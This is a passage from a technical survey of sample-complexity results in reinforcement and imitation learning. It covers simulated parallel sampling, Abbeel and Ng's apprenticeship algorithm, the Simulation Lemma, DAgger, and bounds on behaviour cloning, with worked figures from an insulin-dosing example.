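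4. There are SA pairs, so the probability that at least one is missing after N draws is at most SA × e^(−N p_min/2). This is no more than δ if N is at least (2/p_min) ln(SA/δ).
5. Each draw takes T steps, so the number of transitions sufficient for one call is N × T, or

(2 t_mix/(p_min ln 2)) × ln(2/p_min) × ln(SA/δ).

Take the insulin example with p_min = 0.00025, a tenth of what a policy that visited all 400 pairs equally often would achieve:

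- The waiting time is T = 10 × log₂(8,000), or about 130 steps.
- The number of draws is N = 8,000 × ln(400/0.05) = 8,000 × 8.99, or about 71,900.
- One call therefore takes 130 × 71,900, or about 9.3 million transitions.

That is roughly 187,000 episodes of 50 steps to obtain 400 usable transitions. The bound is conservative. It starts from the 40,000 steps that the rarest pair would take to appear on average with independent draws, then multiplies by about 13 for the longer waits, by 2 for the small remaining distance from the long-run frequencies, and by 9 to cover all 400 pairs with 95 per cent certainty.

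The lemma also determines the degree of the polynomial, which Kearns and Singh left open. Because SA is at most 1/p_min, the bound is t_mix/p_min times logarithmic factors. The data required doubles when the mixing time doubles, and slightly more than doubles when p_min is halved.

The printed proof stops once every pair has appeared, but a simulated call must also return the right next states. To fill this gap, suppose the environment draws a long list of next states for every pair in advance and takes the next entry from the list each time the policy visits that pair. The first entries of all the lists together are exactly what one call to the sampler would return, so a learner that has visited every pair has a perfect copy of a call. The second entries form another, independent call, and so on.

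### From one call to all of them

The proof of Smith and colleagues' main theorem, as printed, does not establish that the total failure probability stays below δ. Phased Q-learning needs m calls in each of K phases, and all of them have to succeed. The proof puts a failure probability of δ/4 into the formula of Lemma 4 and multiplies the result by mK, but the lemma covers only a single call. Read this way, the proof allows each call to fail with probability δ/4, or one time in 80 when δ = 0.05, and the insulin example has 377 × 75 billion = 2.8 × 10¹³ calls.

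The mistake is easy to correct with a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the calls. The failure probability of each call, δ″, is then set to δ/(4mK). It appears only inside a logarithm, ln(SA/δ″), which rises from 10.4 to 41.3 in the example. This roughly quadruples a total that was already about 3 × 10²⁰ transitions.

A different way of counting avoids even this extra data. The learner can record 4mK/p_min draws in one batch, rather than wait for every pair to appear before starting the next call, and then check that every pair has appeared at least mK times. Each pair is expected to appear at least 2mK times, so by Chernoff's inequality the probability that a given pair appears fewer than mK times is at most e^(−mK/4). With 2.8 × 10¹³ calls, this probability is negligible. In the example, this version needs about a fifth of the data used in the printed proof, so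 the conclusion of Lemma 4 carries over to the whole algorithm.

### Learning directly from one trajectory

A learner can also skip the simulation and run asynchronous Q-learning, which updates one pair at each step of the trajectory. Some bounds for this method use the cover time, which is the time the trajectory takes to visit every pair at least once. Even-Dar and Mansour's bound contains the cover time raised to the power 1/(1 − γ) when the learning rate is 1/t, but the power does not depend on γ when the rate is 1/t^ω.

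Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, give a bound in the two quantities that Kearns and Singh chose, the mixing time and the minimum visit probability. With a suitable constant learning rate, the number of steps sufficient for every estimate to be within ε of its true value is, up to logarithmic factors and a constant,

1/(p_min (1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(p_min (1 − γ)).

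The mixing time appears only in the second term, which does not depend on ε and accounts for the time the trajectory takes to settle into its long-run frequencies. For a policy that loses at most 5 in the insulin example, the estimates must be accurate to 0.05. The first term is then 5 × 10¹⁴ and the second is 2 million. An earlier bound by Qu and Wierman, which Li and colleagues cite as the best before theirs, had t_mix/p_min² in place of the 1/p_min in the first term, which would make that term 40,000 times larger here.

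These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are not directly comparable with the 3 × 10²⁰ transitions above. The formulas are comparable if treated alike. Phased Q-learning with simulated calls needs on the order of t_mix/(p_min (1 − γ)⁷ε²) transitions to produce a policy that loses at most ε. When the bound of Li and colleagues is also converted from estimation error to lost reward, its first term has the same seventh power of 1/(1 − γ) but no t_mix. The simulation uses only one transition in every T, so the mixing time multiplies the data needed for every draw.

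Li and colleagues further reduce the amount of data needed with variance reduction, which periodically computes a careful reference estimate and then learns only the difference from it. The first term of their bound for this variant is 1/(p_min (1 − γ)³ε²) for ε up to 1. In the example this is 2 × 10¹¹, or 2,500 times less than for the plain method.

### Who proved it first

Smith and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally proved the claim about exploration policies before them. That is plausible if the claim refers to simulating the parallel sampler. Akavia's project covers only parallel sampling, and the later analyses of Q-learning work directly on the trajectory.

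But Kearns and Singh wanted the simulation in order to get a version of Theorem 1 for data from any suitable fixed policy, and that result was not new in 2023. Even-Dar and Mansour first presented their convergence rates at a conference in 2001, and their 2003 paper covers a continuing trajectory. Li and colleagues had a bound in terms of t_mix and p_min by 2020. Lemma 4 is also closely related to this literature. The time until every pair has appeared is called the cover time, and Li and colleagues discuss its connection with the mixing time in an appendix. Smith and colleagues cite none of these works.

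Simulated calls can still be used with any algorithm designed for parallel samples, including the model-based one, whereas the bounds for asynchronous Q-learning apply only to that algorithm and its variants. The proof for the simulation also takes only a few lines and has explicit constants. For their imitation method, Smith and colleagues needed an offline algorithm with a guarantee they could combine with a bound on the expert data, and phased Q-learning with simulated calls was simple enough to analyse.

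### Deleting rare pairs

None of these proofs covers an exploration policy that never takes some action in some state. Smith and colleagues suspect that dropping the assumption of a positive p_min would require adding other assumptions. Kearns and Singh's alternative was to delete every state-action pair with a long-run frequency below a threshold α.

The sampling part of that claim follows from the proof of Lemma 4 by replacing p_min with α, and SA with 1/α, the largest number of pairs that can remain. With α = 1/100 in the insulin example, the waiting time falls to about 76 steps and the number of draws to about 1,520. Collecting all the frequent pairs once then takes around 116,000 transitions, compared with 9.3 million for all 400 pairs.

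Apart from states left without any action, the difficulty is deciding which pairs are frequent. No finite dataset can reliably separate a frequency just above α from one just below it. Measuring a frequency of about 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about a million independent draws. A workable theorem would therefore have to let the learner either keep or delete any pair with a frequency near α, and the guarantee would have to hold for every reduced MDP that could result.

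## 2005: demonstrations in place of exploration

The 1998 results use data from a policy that explores on the learner's behalf, so somebody still has to run that policy. In 2005, Abbeel and Ng showed that a teacher's demonstrations can replace it. Their main target was E³, Kearns and Singh's algorithm, which decides for itself where to explore.

### How E³ explores

E³ divides states into known and unknown ones. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. The state becomes known once E³ has tried every action often enough to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. E³ then builds a partial model from the known states, plus one extra state that represents all the others, and computes two policies in it. One collects as much reward as possible within the known states, and the other is as likely as possible to leave them. Kearns and Singh prove that either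 the first policy is nearly optimal for the whole environment, or the second has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state soon, or both. If E³ is not given the amount of achievable reward in advance, it explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it tries to collect reward.

The states E³ can reach include the crashes and explosions that Abbeel and Ng warned of. In the insulin example, E³ would repeatedly try all four actions in every state it reached, including stopping the infusion when glucose is dangerously high. Kearns and Singh's guarantee doesn't rule out such harm. In environments with states of no return, they prove only that E³ ends up in a state from which it has a nearly optimal policy. A crashed helicopter meets this condition, because all policies perform equally well after the crash.

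The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened while a human pilot was exploring the limits of the aircraft. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng had also flown many dozens of policies computed to perform well, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth like that. This is the experience of one project, but it explains why they expected policies designed to maximize reward to be gentler than policies designed to gather information.

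### The algorithm

Let α be the loss per episode, relative to the teacher, that we are willing to accept. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task n times. Record every state and action, and average the total rewards to estimate the value of the teacher's policy.
2. Fit a model of the environment to all the data collected so far. In a finite MDP, this means counting next states, as in the model-based algorithm of 1998.
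3. Compute a policy whose value in the model is within α/8 of the best possible.
4. Run this policy on the real system k times and average the total rewards.
5. If the average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, stop and return the policy. Otherwise add the new trials to the data and go back to step 2.

Control engineers already did something similar by hand. When a controller worked in their simulator but failed on the real machine, they adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the failure. Abbeel and Ng wanted to know when engineers can expect this procedure to succeed.

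The teacher does not have to be an expert, because the guarantee is only relative to the teacher's performance. The proof also works if the first model is accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad demonstrations that happen to pass through the right states.

### The Simulation Lemma

The proof relies on a result called the Simulation Lemma, which limits how wrong a model can be about the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh had proved an earlier version for E³. In Abbeel and Ng's version, a state-action pair is well modelled if the total variation distance between its true and estimated next-state distributions is at most ε. (Here ε is an error in the model, not a loss of reward.) Suppose a policy π keeps to well-modelled pairs for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − η. Then its true value J(π) and its value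 in the model Ĵ(π) satisfy

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max.

The first term accounts for mistakes by the model, which can happen at any of H steps with probability at most ε at each step, and each mistake can affect up to H later rewards. The second term accounts for episodes that leave the well-modelled pairs, each of which can add at most HR_max to the error in the estimate.

In the insulin example, if ε = 0.001 and η = 0.02, the bound is 50² × 0.001 + 0.02 × 50 = 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, out of a possible 50. If ε = 0.02, the first term alone reaches the maximum of 50, so the bound is uninformative.

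This is partly a weakness of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds up the errors of successive steps even after they exceed the total probability of 1. They follow the probability that model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. When the model is accurate about rewards and every pair is well modelled, this gives a bound of H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε for rewards between 0 and 1:

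| Model error ε | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 31.5 |

Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose that in the model a patient stays in range forever with a reward of 1 per step, while in reality the patient has a chance of ε at each step of moving permanently to a state without reward. The error then equals the bound. Even the best bound therefore requires an accurate model, because an error of 1 per cent per step can reduce the total reward by a fifth.

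The lemma is useful for learning from demonstrations because it only requires the model to be accurate on the state-action pairs the policy visits. If clinicians always take the same action in the same state, they use at most 100 of the 400 pairs. With enough data on those pairs, the model can be used to evaluate the clinicians' policy, even if it is completely wrong about the rest.

### Theorem 3

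For finite MDPs, Theorem 3 guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops and returns a policy whose value is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, R_max, S and A. The guarantee needs only polynomially many demonstrations n and trials per round k. The theorem also covers some continuous systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus random noise.

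The proof relies on two facts, the first of which is that the model stays accurate along the teacher's path. With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for the state-action pairs the teacher visits often, so by the Simulation Lemma it gives roughly the right value for the teacher's policy. In a finite MDP, later data cannot make the model less accurate on these pairs, because each pair has its own estimate and another visit only adds a sample from the same distribution.

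The other fact is that a policy can fail only by visiting badly modelled pairs. Suppose α = 5 and the teacher's measured average is 40. The proof allows an error of α/16, or about 0.3, in each measured average, and an error of α/8, or about 0.6, in the model's value for the teacher. If the new policy fails the test:

- Its measured average is below 37.5, so its true value is below 37.8.
- The teacher's true value is at least 39.7, so the teacher's value in the model is at least 39.1.
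- The new policy is within α/8 of the best policy in the model, so its value there is at least 38.4.

The model therefore overestimates the new policy's value by at least 0.6. By the Simulation Lemma, an error this large means that in each trial the policy has a probability of at least α/(16HR_max), or 0.6 per cent, of visiting a pair whose estimated distribution is off by more than α/(16H²R_max), or 0.000125. Each such visit adds a sample of that pair, and after enough samples the pair is well modelled. Since there are only 400 pairs, the failures must eventually stop.

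With δ = 0.05, the explicit bounds in the proof require about 10¹⁸ demonstrations and allow up to 6 × 10¹⁷ rounds of about 590,000 trials each. Abbeel and Ng were trying to show polynomial growth, and their counting is loose. They count at most one useful visit per round, however many trials it contains, and they use on the order of S² samples to model a state-action pair well, when on the order of S is enough. As in 1998, the bounds are no guide to practice, and they put no useful limit on how often the real system might fail.

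### The risks that remain

The algorithm never runs a policy just to reach unfamiliar states. But it is not a strict batch method, because it runs untested policies on the real system, where a failure can damage a helicopter or harm a patient. The learner must also know the reward function to compute a good policy in its model.

A policy can pass the test and still be dangerous, since the test measures only average reward. For example, if the teacher averages a reward of 40 per episode, a policy could match the teacher except in one episode in 20, where it crashes at the start and gets no reward. Its average would be 38, which passes when α = 5.

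A policy that only seeks reward may also explore by accident. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model can badly underestimate the harm of going where there are few data, which leads the computed policy to go there. Suppose clinicians never stopped the insulin of patients in the highest glucose band. The learner has no samples of that action but must still predict its outcome. If it treats all next states as equally likely, stopping the insulin seems to bring many patients straight back into range, while the actions the clinicians used mostly lead to other high readings. The best policy in the model is then to stop the insulin of the patients who need it most. Running that policy would correct the model, but it would harm patients. Theorem 3 does not rule this out, because its proof holds whatever the model assumes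 about untried state-action pairs. A learner that assumes the worst about those pairs would avoid this mistake.

Ross and Bagnell also analyse the strict batch version, which stops after step 3 and never tests the policy. Their bound on the loss contains the largest ratio between how often the learned policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the learned policy uses a pair that the teacher never tried, the ratio is infinite and the policy can be arbitrarily worse than the teacher's. They also show that the bound is tight, so a better proof could not remove the problem without further assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such errors through real trials.

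Ross and Bagnell compared the two approaches on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, using linear models that could not represent the simulated helicopter exactly. They tried three sources of data for the batch method: the expert controller, the same controller with noise added, and random samples near the desired flight path. In each of two hovering tests, the batch method learned to hover well from only one of the three. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved on its first policy but then stopped improving. This result is consistent with Theorem 3, which applies only when the true system is among the models the learner considers.

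Ross and Bagnell blame the lack of expert demonstrations after the first round. In a linear model, all states share parameters, so data from the learner's own flights can outweigh the demonstrations and make the model less accurate along the expert's path. Their method takes half of each round's new data from a fixed source, such as the expert, and half from the current policy. It learned to hover well with each of the three fixed sources and eventually outperformed the expert controller. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) reports a further improvement on the helicopter task with the same amount of real data. Both methods still run unfinished policies on the real system.

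### Asking for demonstrations only when necessary

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm takes all its demonstrations at the start. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), the learner instead reports before each episode how much reward it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if this is too far below the teacher's own value. If the teacher's value is 40 and the permitted loss is 5, the threshold could be 37.5. This reserves demonstrations for things the learner would take too long to discover alone. For example, one demonstration reveals the combination of a lock with 20 binary switches, which could otherwise take about a million attempts to find. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations is polynomial in the number of times the learner's model undervalues a policy. In a simulated block-stacking task, the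 learner needed only one demonstration in nearly all of 30 runs and learned the remaining probabilities by itself. But this approach assumes that avoiding demonstrations matters far more than avoiding mistakes. A learner that overestimates its reward gets no demonstration and discovers its error by failing. A program can learn an ordinary finite MDP by exploring, so in the insulin example the learner can be expected to receive no demonstrations and to try the dangerous actions itself.

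## 2010 to 2021: how many demonstrations copying needs

Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, behaviour cloning needs no reward function and no trials on the real system. The main theoretical objection to it was compounding error. Between 2010 and 2021, theorists worked out how much this error can worsen performance, how many demonstrations keep that loss small, and whether a different method could avoid it.

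### The cost of a first mistake

Supervised learning assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as the examples the program will later be used on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this is false for imitation, because the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches next. They showed that if the expert is deterministic and the learner would choose a different action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, the learner's total reward over an episode of H steps can be up to εH² lower than the expert's. Doubling the length of the episode can therefore quadruple the loss.

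To see where H² comes from, follow one episode up to the learner's first mistake. Until then the learner has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is still in states the expert would visit, and its error rate is still ε. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first one comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the learner earns nothing from then on and loses the rewards of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Its expected loss is therefore at most

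Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (H − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1),

which is less than εH(H + 1)/2. In numbers:

| Error rate ε | Worst-case loss, H = 50 | Worst-case loss, H = 100 | Loss for H = 50 if each mistake costs only one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 37.2 | 0.5 |

The loss can be even larger if the mistakes come early. An average error rate of ε over H steps can mean an error probability of εH at the first step and zero afterwards. The learner then loses all H rewards with probability εH, so its expected loss is the full εH².

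The effect also occurs outside control problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program is wrong 1 per cent of the time when it is given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own predictions instead, the paper's formula gives an average of 9.4 errors in a sequence of 50, compared with 0.5 if errors did not lead to further errors.

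### DAgger

One remedy is to train the learner in the states it will actually reach. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proposed two algorithms that gradually pass control from the expert to the learner over many episodes. The first trains a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. The second builds a random mixture of policies, and its analysis requires on the order of H² log H rounds of training, or about 10,000 for H = 50.

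DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the simpler method that Ross and colleagues presented at a conference in 2011:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data and returns to step 2.
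5. After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The guarantee depends on how much harm a single wrong action can do. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself loses at most uHε per episode. If clinicians can limit the loss from any wrong insulin dose to u = 2, an error rate of 1 per cent leads to a loss of at most 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 25 under the εH² bound. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as H and the bound is εH² again. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose error rate in its own states is close to the lowest that the chosen type of policy allows.

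DAgger cannot work from a fixed dataset. It needs expert labels for the states the learner reaches, and those states depend on a policy that does not exist until training is under way. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still describes this as the difference between the two approaches: interactive methods run the learner's policy during training, so they can train it on the states it will face in use. In a hospital, this would mean letting an unfinished policy dose patients while clinicians recorded what they would have done instead. The expert can choose some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy makes the most mistakes, but Ross and colleagues report that it often works best to give the learner full control from the second round onwards. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes did no harm, and it outperformed earlier methods.

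### From error rates to demonstrations

The bound εH² gives the loss for a known error rate, but not the number of demonstrations needed to achieve that rate. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out that number in 2020 for finite MDPs. They allow the transition probabilities, the rewards and the expert's policy to change from step to step, so the learner cannot infer the expert's action in a state at step 11 from a demonstration that visits that state at step 10. In the insulin example, the learner has to know the expert's action for up to 100 × 50 = 5,000 combinations of state and step.

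Their results, for the average loss per episode and without constants, are:

| What the learner has | Expert | Loss of the best known method | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Deterministic | SH²/n | SH²/n |
| Demonstrations only | Stochastic | SH² log n / n | SH²/n |
| Live queries to the expert for n episodes | Deterministic | SH²/n | SH²/n |
| Demonstrations and exact dynamics | Deterministic | SH^(3/2)/n | SH/n |

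A stochastic expert is one who chooses at random among several actions. The method in the first row is behaviour cloning, and the proof of its bound is short:

1. If some demonstration was in state s at step t, the learner knows the expert's action there and copies it. It can only go wrong in states that no demonstration visited at that step.
2. Let p be the probability that the expert is in state s at step t. All n demonstrations miss this state with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the learner's average error rate at that step.
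3. Whatever p is, this product is at most 4/(9n).
4. There are S states, so the average error rate at each step is at most 4S/(9n).
5. By Ross and Bagnell's result, the average loss is at most H² times this, or 4SH²/(9n).

Step 3 shows which states cause the trouble. With 1,000 demonstrations:

| Probability that the expert is in the state | Probability that all demonstrations miss it | Contribution to the error rate |
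|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

With n demonstrated episodes, the states that add most to the learner's error are those the expert visits about once in n episodes. More common states almost certainly appear in the data, and much rarer ones come up too seldom to matter much.

Ignoring constants, the bound for 1,000 trajectories in the insulin example is 100 × 50²/1,000 = 250, which is uninformative because the learner cannot lose more than 50. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1, or 0.02 per step, takes about 250,000 trajectories. Keeping the constants and replacing H² with H(H + 1)/2, as in the sum over the first mistake, reduces the requirement to about 57,000. We can make this replacement because the limit on the error rate is the same at every step.

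The number of actions does not appear in the bound, because a single visit to a state shows which action a deterministic expert takes there. The bound also holds if S counts only the states the expert might be in at a given step. If the clinicians keep their patients within 10 of the 100 states, a tenth of the data is enough.

Rajaraman and colleagues add a term of order √S H² log(H/δ)/n to get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ rather than on average. In the insulin example, with δ = 0.05 and the constants from their proof, the resulting bound is 5.7 times the average one, compared with 20 times if Markov's inequality were used instead.

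Some of the dependence on H comes from allowing the expert to follow a different rule at every step. If the expert's rule stays the same throughout the episode, the learner can pool records from different steps. It then goes wrong only after reaching a state that no demonstration visited at any time. By the same argument, the probability of this is at most 4S/(9n) per episode, so the loss is of order SH/n. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study the role of episode length for general classes of policies in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

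Trial and error would take far more data than even the larger figure. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives √(H³SA/n) as the best possible rate for a reinforcement learning agent that explores for n episodes and sees the rewards. Ignoring constants again, reaching a loss of 1 in the insulin example would take 50 million episodes of exploration, 200 times the larger number of demonstrations.

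### A stochastic expert

If the expert acts at random, one visit to a state no longer reveals the expert's full policy there. Suppose clinicians raise the infusion in half of all cases and hold it in the other half. After 100 visits to a state, the recorded share of raises will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Ross and Bagnell's result generalises naturally if the error rate is taken to be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. This distance shrinks only in proportion to √(A/n), even with a single state, so the bound is much worse than for a deterministic expert.

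Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with a different proof. Their learner, Mimic-Emp, chooses each action as often as the expert did in the same state at the same step, and chooses uniformly at random in unseen states. The proof imagines that the expert draws a long list of actions for every state and step in advance and then works through the lists while giving the demonstrations. The dataset reveals the beginning of each list that the expert used. Now compare two policies:

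- The first policy plays the first action on each list that the dataset has revealed, and a random action elsewhere. Averaged over datasets, it earns the same reward as Mimic-Emp, since the first recorded action is as representative as any other.
- The second policy plays the first action on every list, including those the dataset has not revealed. No learner could run it. But every first action is a draw from the expert's own probabilities, so on average this policy earns exactly what the expert earns.

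The two policies act differently only after reaching a state that is not in the data. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this happens with probability at most SH ln(n)/n per episode, and when it does, the loss is at most H. The logarithm appears because the lists also influenced which states the demonstrations reached, so the second policy and the dataset are not independent. In the insulin example, the logarithm raises the number of trajectories needed for a loss of 1 from 250,000 to about 3.8 million.

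Averaging over datasets matters more here than for a deterministic expert. In the raise-or-hold example, the learner may do worse than the clinicians if the dataset contains too many raises, and does better if it contains too few. These differences cancel over all datasets, but with any single dataset the difference can still be of order 1/√n. Because the loss can be negative, Markov's inequality can't be used to bound the loss for a single dataset from the average.

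### Why no method can do better in the worst case

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss grows as εH². The learner's expected cost is (1 − εH) times the expert's cost plus εH², as if a fraction εH of its episodes went wrong at every step. The bound therefore cannot be improved when only the policy's error rate is known. A learner with data can do better in this example. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning needs only a single expert trajectory to match the expert's expected cost.

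To prove a lower bound for every learner, Rajaraman and colleagues construct the following environment:

- One of the S states is bad. It gives no reward, and no action leads out of it.
- Of the other states, one is common and S − 2 are rare. Every episode starts in a random state, and each rare state has a probability of 1/(n + 1).
- For every state and step, one action is right, chosen at random when the environment is set up. The expert always takes it.
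- The right action earns a reward of 1, and the next state is again a random draw with the same probabilities. Any other action leads to the bad state.

The expert earns the maximum of H. After n demonstrations, each rare state has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the data at any given step. In a missing state, the learner has no information about the right action, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/A. If it guesses wrong, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

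For n = 1,000 in the insulin example, a learner that hasn't yet made a mistake meets a state missing from the demonstrations at 3.6 per cent of steps and guesses wrong three times out of four, so its error rate is 2.7 per cent. Summing over the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives an average loss of 23 out of 50. No algorithm can avoid this loss. Reducing the average loss to 1 in every such environment takes about 34,000 demonstrations. For cloning, 57,000 are always enough, so the worst-case requirement lies between these two figures.

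Live queries don't help in this environment. A learner that departs from the expert's action falls into the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It can do no better than ask for the right action at every step and follow it, which produces the same n trajectories that the expert would have recorded alone. In the worst case, DAgger therefore cannot improve on behaviour cloning. This agrees with DAgger's own guarantee, because no expert can recover from the bad state, as with the crashed helicopter, so a single wrong action can make the episode worse by up to u = H. When an expert can recover from a mistake, as drivers and clinicians often can, u is smaller and live queries can help. In environments where recovery is impossible, letting the learner act during training adds risk without improving the worst-case guarantee.

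### Learning with known dynamics

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can choose a sensible action even in a state that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. It doesn't know what the expert would do there, but it can work out where each action is likely to lead and steer towards states where the expert would probably be at that point in the task.

One way to use this knowledge is to match frequencies. The learner counts how often the expert was in each state and took each action at each step, and computes a policy that would produce nearly the same frequencies. With n demonstrations, the estimated frequencies at each step are off by about √(S/n), so the loss is of order H√(S/n). Rajaraman and colleagues place GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) in this category. The bound is the square root of the one for cloning, so matching has the better bound when data are scarce,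 for example 16 compared with 250 for 1,000 trajectories, and cloning has the better bound once both fall below 1.

Matching ignores the fact that the learner knows exactly what a deterministic expert does in every state in the data. Mimic-MD, which Rajaraman and colleagues proposed in 2020, copies the expert where it can and matches frequencies only for the rest:

1. Divide the demonstrations at random into two halves.
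2. In every state that appears in the first half at a given step, commit to copying the expert's action.
3. In the second half, find the trajectories that at some point enter a state missing from the first half. From that point on, count how often they visit each state-action pair at each step.
4. Among all policies that satisfy step 2, use the known transition probabilities to find the one whose own frequencies after entering a missing state are closest to these counts.

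The division is necessary because no trajectory in the first half visits a state missing from that half. Only separate data can show what the expert does in those states and afterwards.

The improvement comes from having fewer episodes to match. By step t, the expert has entered a missing state in at most about a fraction St/n of episodes. Estimating how these episodes are distributed over S states gives an error of about √(S/n) × √(St/n) = S√t/n. Summing over all H steps gives a loss of order SH^(3/2)/n. The matching bound H√(S/n) also holds for Mimic-MD and is smaller when data are scarce, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two.

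Ignoring constants, Mimic-MD needs about 35,000 trajectories for a loss of 1 in the insulin example, a seventh of the 250,000 that cloning needs. With the constants from the proofs included, the Mimic-MD bound requires about 189,000 trajectories and the cloning bound only 57,000. Mimic-MD has the better proven guarantee only for episodes longer than about 575 steps. This may be due to a loose proof rather than to the algorithm, but the theory does not establish an advantage for Mimic-MD in episodes of 50 steps.

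The bound also assumes a deterministic expert. For a stochastic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give no better bound when the dynamics are known than when they are unknown. If the transition probabilities are only approximately right, the method still works, but with an additional loss that depends on how wrong they are.

### Is H^(3/2) the best possible?

In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proved only that a learner with known dynamics must lose at least on the order of SH/n in the worst case. In their construction, each episode stays in its starting state for all H steps. If that state is missing from the data, knowing the dynamics doesn't help, because the learner can't move to another state. This left a gap of a factor of √H between the lower bound and the guarantee for Mimic-MD. It was also unclear whether a computer could carry out step 4 in a reasonable time.

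Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions in a 2021 paper. They showed that Step 4 can be rewritten as a convex optimisation problem, solvable in time polynomial in S, A and H. They also showed that the loss of Mimic-MD grows almost linearly in H when there are only two states, but that no learner can avoid a loss of order H^(3/2)/n in the worst case when there are three or more.

Their main example has four states. A patient starts in a stable state and at each step has a 1 in n chance of an emergency. In an emergency, the expert takes one of two actions. One leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads permanently to a state with no reward. The expert's choice depends on the time step and need not be the better action.

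At about 37 per cent of steps, no demonstration contains an emergency, so the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in one. Each unknown choice changes the later probability of being in the rewarding state by about 1/n. The unknown choices behave like coin flips and partly cancel, so after t steps the uncertainty about this probability is of order √t/n. Summed over the whole episode, it is of order H^(3/2)/n.

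This uncertainty about how much reward the expert earns also limits imitation. Suppose a learner could always find a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert, whatever the reward function. That would include both a reward r and its opposite, 1 − r, so the policy could be neither much worse nor much better than the expert's under r. With known dynamics, the learner could then calculate its own policy's value and use it to estimate the expert's accurately. Accurate imitation is therefore impossible here, because no accurate estimate is possible.

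The result settles how the loss depends on H but not how many demonstrations are necessary, because the new lower bound has no factor S. In the insulin example, ignoring constants, the new bound requires 354 trajectories for a loss of 1, while the older bound SH/n requires 5,000. Mimic-MD is guaranteed to reach that loss with 35,000, seven times as many as the older bound requires.

The argument with opposite rewards also fails if the expert is known to be optimal, because an expert who is optimal for r is usually poor for 1 − r. Rajaraman and colleagues find a better method for this case. In the four-state example, suppose the demonstrations contain 50 emergencies and the expert took the first action in 30 of them. The learner then takes the first action with probability 0.6 in every emergency, regardless of the step, to match the expert's probability of being in the rewarding state at the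 last step. Averaged over datasets, the two probabilities match to within about 1/n, and this error does not grow with H. A more elaborate version keeps the loss in the whole example to order H log(nH)/n with 99 per cent probability.

Optimality matters because gains and losses can otherwise cancel, as with the stochastic expert, making the average loss small even when some losses are large. No policy can outperform an optimal expert, so the loss is never negative and Markov's inequality applies.

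The method for matching a single state works in any finite MDP, but it produces a different policy for each state. Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether one policy can match all states at once. If it can, the loss would fall to order SH/n when the dynamics are known and the expert is optimal. When the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert does not reduce the worst-case loss, because the expert in the lower-bound construction already earns the maximum reward.

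## 2019 to 2023: rewarding the learner for staying within the expert's data

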